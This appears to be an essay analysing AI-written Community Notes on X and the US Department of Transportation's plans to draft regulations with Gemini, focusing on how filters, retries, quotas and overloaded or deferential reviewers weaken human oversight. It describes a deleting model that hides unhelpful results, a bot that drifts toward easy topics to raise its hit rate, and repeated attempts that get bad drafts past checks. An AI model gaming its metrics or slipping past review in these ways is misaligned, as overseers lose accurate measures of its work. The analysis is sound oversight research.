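The table follows the posts in the largest of the lists that X offers to AI writers, over 28 days in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Left after the post filter | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a note sent to raters | 8,981 |
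| With a published note | 946 |

Models filtered out the drafts on nearly 68,000 posts, and raters could judge notes on about 9,000. The program submitted notes on 12% of the posts for which it had drafts on this larger list, compared with 20% to 30% on the three smaller lists. Miller and colleagues defend the filtering as a way to save raters' time. In June, the Community Writer produced half of the published notes with only 22% of all ratings.

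The post filter sometimes discards posts that deserve a note. Before filtering, the largest list covered 73.4% of the posts on which people had a note published, and afterwards it covered 55.8%, so the filter removed about a quarter of those the list had covered. Nobody can calculate the equivalent loss for the rejected drafts, because no one outside the program has rated them. X could estimate it by sending raters a small random sample of the drafts that the rejectors would normally stop.

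This screening is close to self-review because one model that writes drafts and one that rejects them are both versions of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. They may well apply the same standards for what counts as a good source, and neither can learn from a draft that no rater saw.

The deleting model can remove a note after only three ratings if it is very confident, and otherwise after five. A note generally needs about five ratings to get an unhelpful verdict and ten to get a helpful one, so some notes disappear before people could have reached either verdict. The deletions also make the writer's record look better, because a note withdrawn before a verdict never counts as unhelpful. Miller and colleagues therefore report deleted and unhelpful notes together as "low quality".

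Collaborative notes go through automatic checks too, including one in which a language model estimates accuracy. If a draft fails, the system can try again up to ten times. Repeated attempts weaken any imperfect check. Suppose that every draft on some post contains a serious error and that the check wrongly passes 10% of such drafts. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

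1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

so a check that stops 90% of bad drafts would stop only about 35% of bad posts. The real attempts are unlikely to be independent, which could make the chance lower.

X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, based on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. DiResta reports that her election bot began to write about health because it needed better numbers, and that its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well. The quota therefore discourages notes about elections, even though it has no rule about them.

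Miller and colleagues state as a founding principle that users, rather than the platform or an AI, control which notes appear on X. No note reaches the public without human support, but users no longer fully control the earlier steps, where filters can keep some notes from raters. A person can still write a note on any post, so the filters can't completely keep a subject from raters. Residents who saw only five of 40 flood proposals would have no such remedy unless the city let them return a rejected proposal to the ballot.

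### Plans to draft federal rules with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft its regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. A mistake in a federal safety rule can do more harm than a misleading note on X, because the rule binds people for years, while X can replace a note within hours.

Most of what is known concerns intentions. According to people who attended a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later described a goal of taking a rule from idea to complete draft in 30 days, with Gemini producing a first draft in no more than 20 minutes. ProPublica reported this from notes of an internal meeting.

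There is much less evidence of actual use. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the claim, and one called it marketing.

The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, had an even larger plan. In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained a presentation that proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A program would draft the documents, and lawyers would edit them. If the program also chose which rules to cut, it would do much of the screening as well as the drafting. The presentation is not evidence that agencies have carried out the plan.

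### Speed and the duty to give reasons

The case for using AI is strongest where delay does harm. Writing or revising a complicated regulation can take months or years, and meanwhile an outdated rule stays in force. Much of the accompanying text is routine, and the presenter at the demonstration reportedly called it "word salad". If a model wrote the routine parts in minutes, staff could use the saved time for the questions that need judgment. Some researchers told ProPublica that AI could be a useful research assistant if people supervised it closely.

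Zerzan's own argument was less careful. According to the meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and that "we want good enough". But the department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and a draft that is good enough for a routine notice may be inadequate for a rule on any of these.

The legal objection is that US law requires federal rules to rest on reasoned decision-making. It can be set out as follows:

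1. The law gives the power to make a rule to the agency, on condition that the agency has reasons for its choices.
2. The agency has to explain those reasons, and a court can strike the rule down if they are inadequate.
3. A model can produce a plausible explanation for a choice that nobody at the agency has thought through.
4. So an official who approves the text without working through the choice may have an explanation but no reasons of the agency's own.

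In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the US Department of Transportation's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The department had concluded that automatic belts might do little good because people could detach them. The Court ruled against the department partly because its explanation had not addressed the option of requiring airbags alone.

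A minister or agency head rarely drafts a rule, but adopts the staff's reasons by approving them. Supporters of AI drafting can fairly cite this practice to show that officials need not write the documents they sign. But an agency head can ask the staff which alternatives they rejected and why, and the staff can answer from memory. Reviewers can put the same question to a model, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the draft.

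The objection is therefore much stronger against a model that suggests the options, picks one and then justifies it than against a model that writes up a decision people have already made. An agency could keep its own record of the alternatives its staff considered before anyone asked for a draft. If it also used a model to anticipate objections, it would need to remember that the models in DOCKET rarely opposed a proposed rule.

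### Too many drafts for the reviewers

Human review can satisfy every formal requirement and still add almost nothing, most simply because reviewers lack time. Suppose an agency has ten lawyers who can each spend 30 hours a week on review. If they receive ten draft rules a week, each draft gets 30 hours. If a model makes it possible to send them 100, each gets three hours, and the agency can still truthfully say that a lawyer reviewed every rule.

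The Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before ProPublica's report. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argued that the loss of experts made the drafting plan especially risky. Faster drafting and fewer reviewers both reduce the time available to review each rule.

Community Notes is overloaded as well. R Street Institute found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes had not yet received a verdict, though some of these had plenty of ratings and lacked a verdict because their support came from one side. Of the notes without a verdict in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs. Unnecessary notes make the shortage of ratings worse. Raters marked AI notes as not needed 277,282 times in seven months, which took about 6,900 hours at the institute's assumed 1.5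 minutes per rating.

The consequences of overload depend on what happens to a draft that nobody has properly read. X doesn't show a note until enough people have supported it, so a shortage of raters keeps good notes from the public and rarely lets bad ones through. An agency with a 30-day target has the opposite incentive, because approving a half-read draft is the easiest option when the deadline arrives. A city that can't review all the proposals in time should therefore delay the ballot or shorten the list openly, for example by asking for fewer proposals, rather than accept unread ones.

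### Deference to a fluent draft

A reviewer with enough time may still trust the draft too much. Suppose that an engineer working alone would notice 60% of serious faults, but that in half of all cases she accepts a well-written draft without really checking it. If a share d of the drafts gets this treatment and she would otherwise catch a share p of the faults, she catches

(1 − d) × p

which here is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The records would show only that she approves most drafts, and that could equally mean that the drafts are good. To tell the difference, the city could include a few proposals with known faults among the ones she reviews, and remove them before anyone makes a decision.

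Raters on X often call AI notes unnecessary, so they don't simply defer to them. But a rater can see that a note misses a joke just by reading the post. Checking whether a source supports a statistic takes longer, and the volunteers may not do it. Their praise for AI notes' sources shows that they liked the look of them, and perhaps that they opened some. The praise had some basis, since Li and Bakker found that the websites cited in AI notes had somewhat higher outside ratings than those cited in human notes. However, a reliable website can still be a poor source for a particular claim.

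The task people are given also affects what they find. One employee at the December demonstration concluded that the staff's future job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading directs attention to what is on the page. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of a proposed rule, but an employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text. That omission was obvious to someone who knew what such a notice must contain, but a missing alternative, like the airbags in the 1983 case, is much harder to notice from the page alone.

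For the flood ballot, the official could ask reviewers to write down the main options and their main concerns before they read the model's list. If three of them have written "clear the drain by the school" and none of the list's 40 proposals mentions the drain, they will probably see the gap. If they read the list first, they may think 40 proposals are more than enough and not notice that the drain is missing.

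### Reviewers who rely on the model's own summary

Reviewers who face a long draft will be tempted to have a model summarise it. If the same model wrote the draft, the review may lose the independence that made a human useful. A model that underestimates the price of pumps won't list that price as a risk in its summary. If a summary includes half of the serious faults and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, she catches only 40% of the total, even though she is a good judge of what she sees.

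A human reviewer can depend on AI even before there is a summary to read. DiResta approves every note before her bot submits it, so she can veto any of them, a power that many operators of AI writers may not use. But by then several models have chosen the post, collected the evidence and checked one another's work. She also found that many state and local government websites block automated access, so her bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. A person who read only the bot's evidence could miss an official correction that a county had posted on its website hours earlier.

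Li and colleagues propose better assistance for raters, in which one AI criticises a note, checks its sources and looks for evidence against it, while another defends it. The rater then judges between the two. This could direct a short review to the points that matter, but it helps less if both AIs share the writer's mistake, since neither would raise it.

An official who uses summaries could at least read a few randomly chosen proposals in full, along with their original sources. If she finds serious problems that the summaries left out, she should stop relying on them for the rest of the proposals.

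### Signs of who wrote the text

Reviewers may also react to who wrote a proposal. X labels AI notes for raters, so comparisons between AI and human notes also reflect raters' opinions of AI. De and colleagues found that 4.8% of the suggestions on collaborative notes objected to the use of AI in the system, but other raters may trust a machine more than an anonymous stranger. The published rates don't show which reaction is more common.

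Even with the label removed, an experienced rater could often guess whether a person or an AI wrote a note. R Street Institute found that the median AI note had 363 characters and the median human note 245. Every AI note contained a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, and AI notes averaged 2.2 links against 1.4. The official could reduce these differences in the flood proposals by having everyone, including the model, use the same short form.

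Whether to hide who wrote a proposal depends on the purpose of the review. Reviewers looking for faults do better without knowing, because a detail such as the price of a pump is right or wrong whoever wrote it. But residents deciding how their city will be run may reasonably care that a company's software wrote a proposal, particularly if that company would profit from it. The city can serve both purposes by having reviewers record their scores before they learn who wrote each proposal, then telling everyone before the vote.
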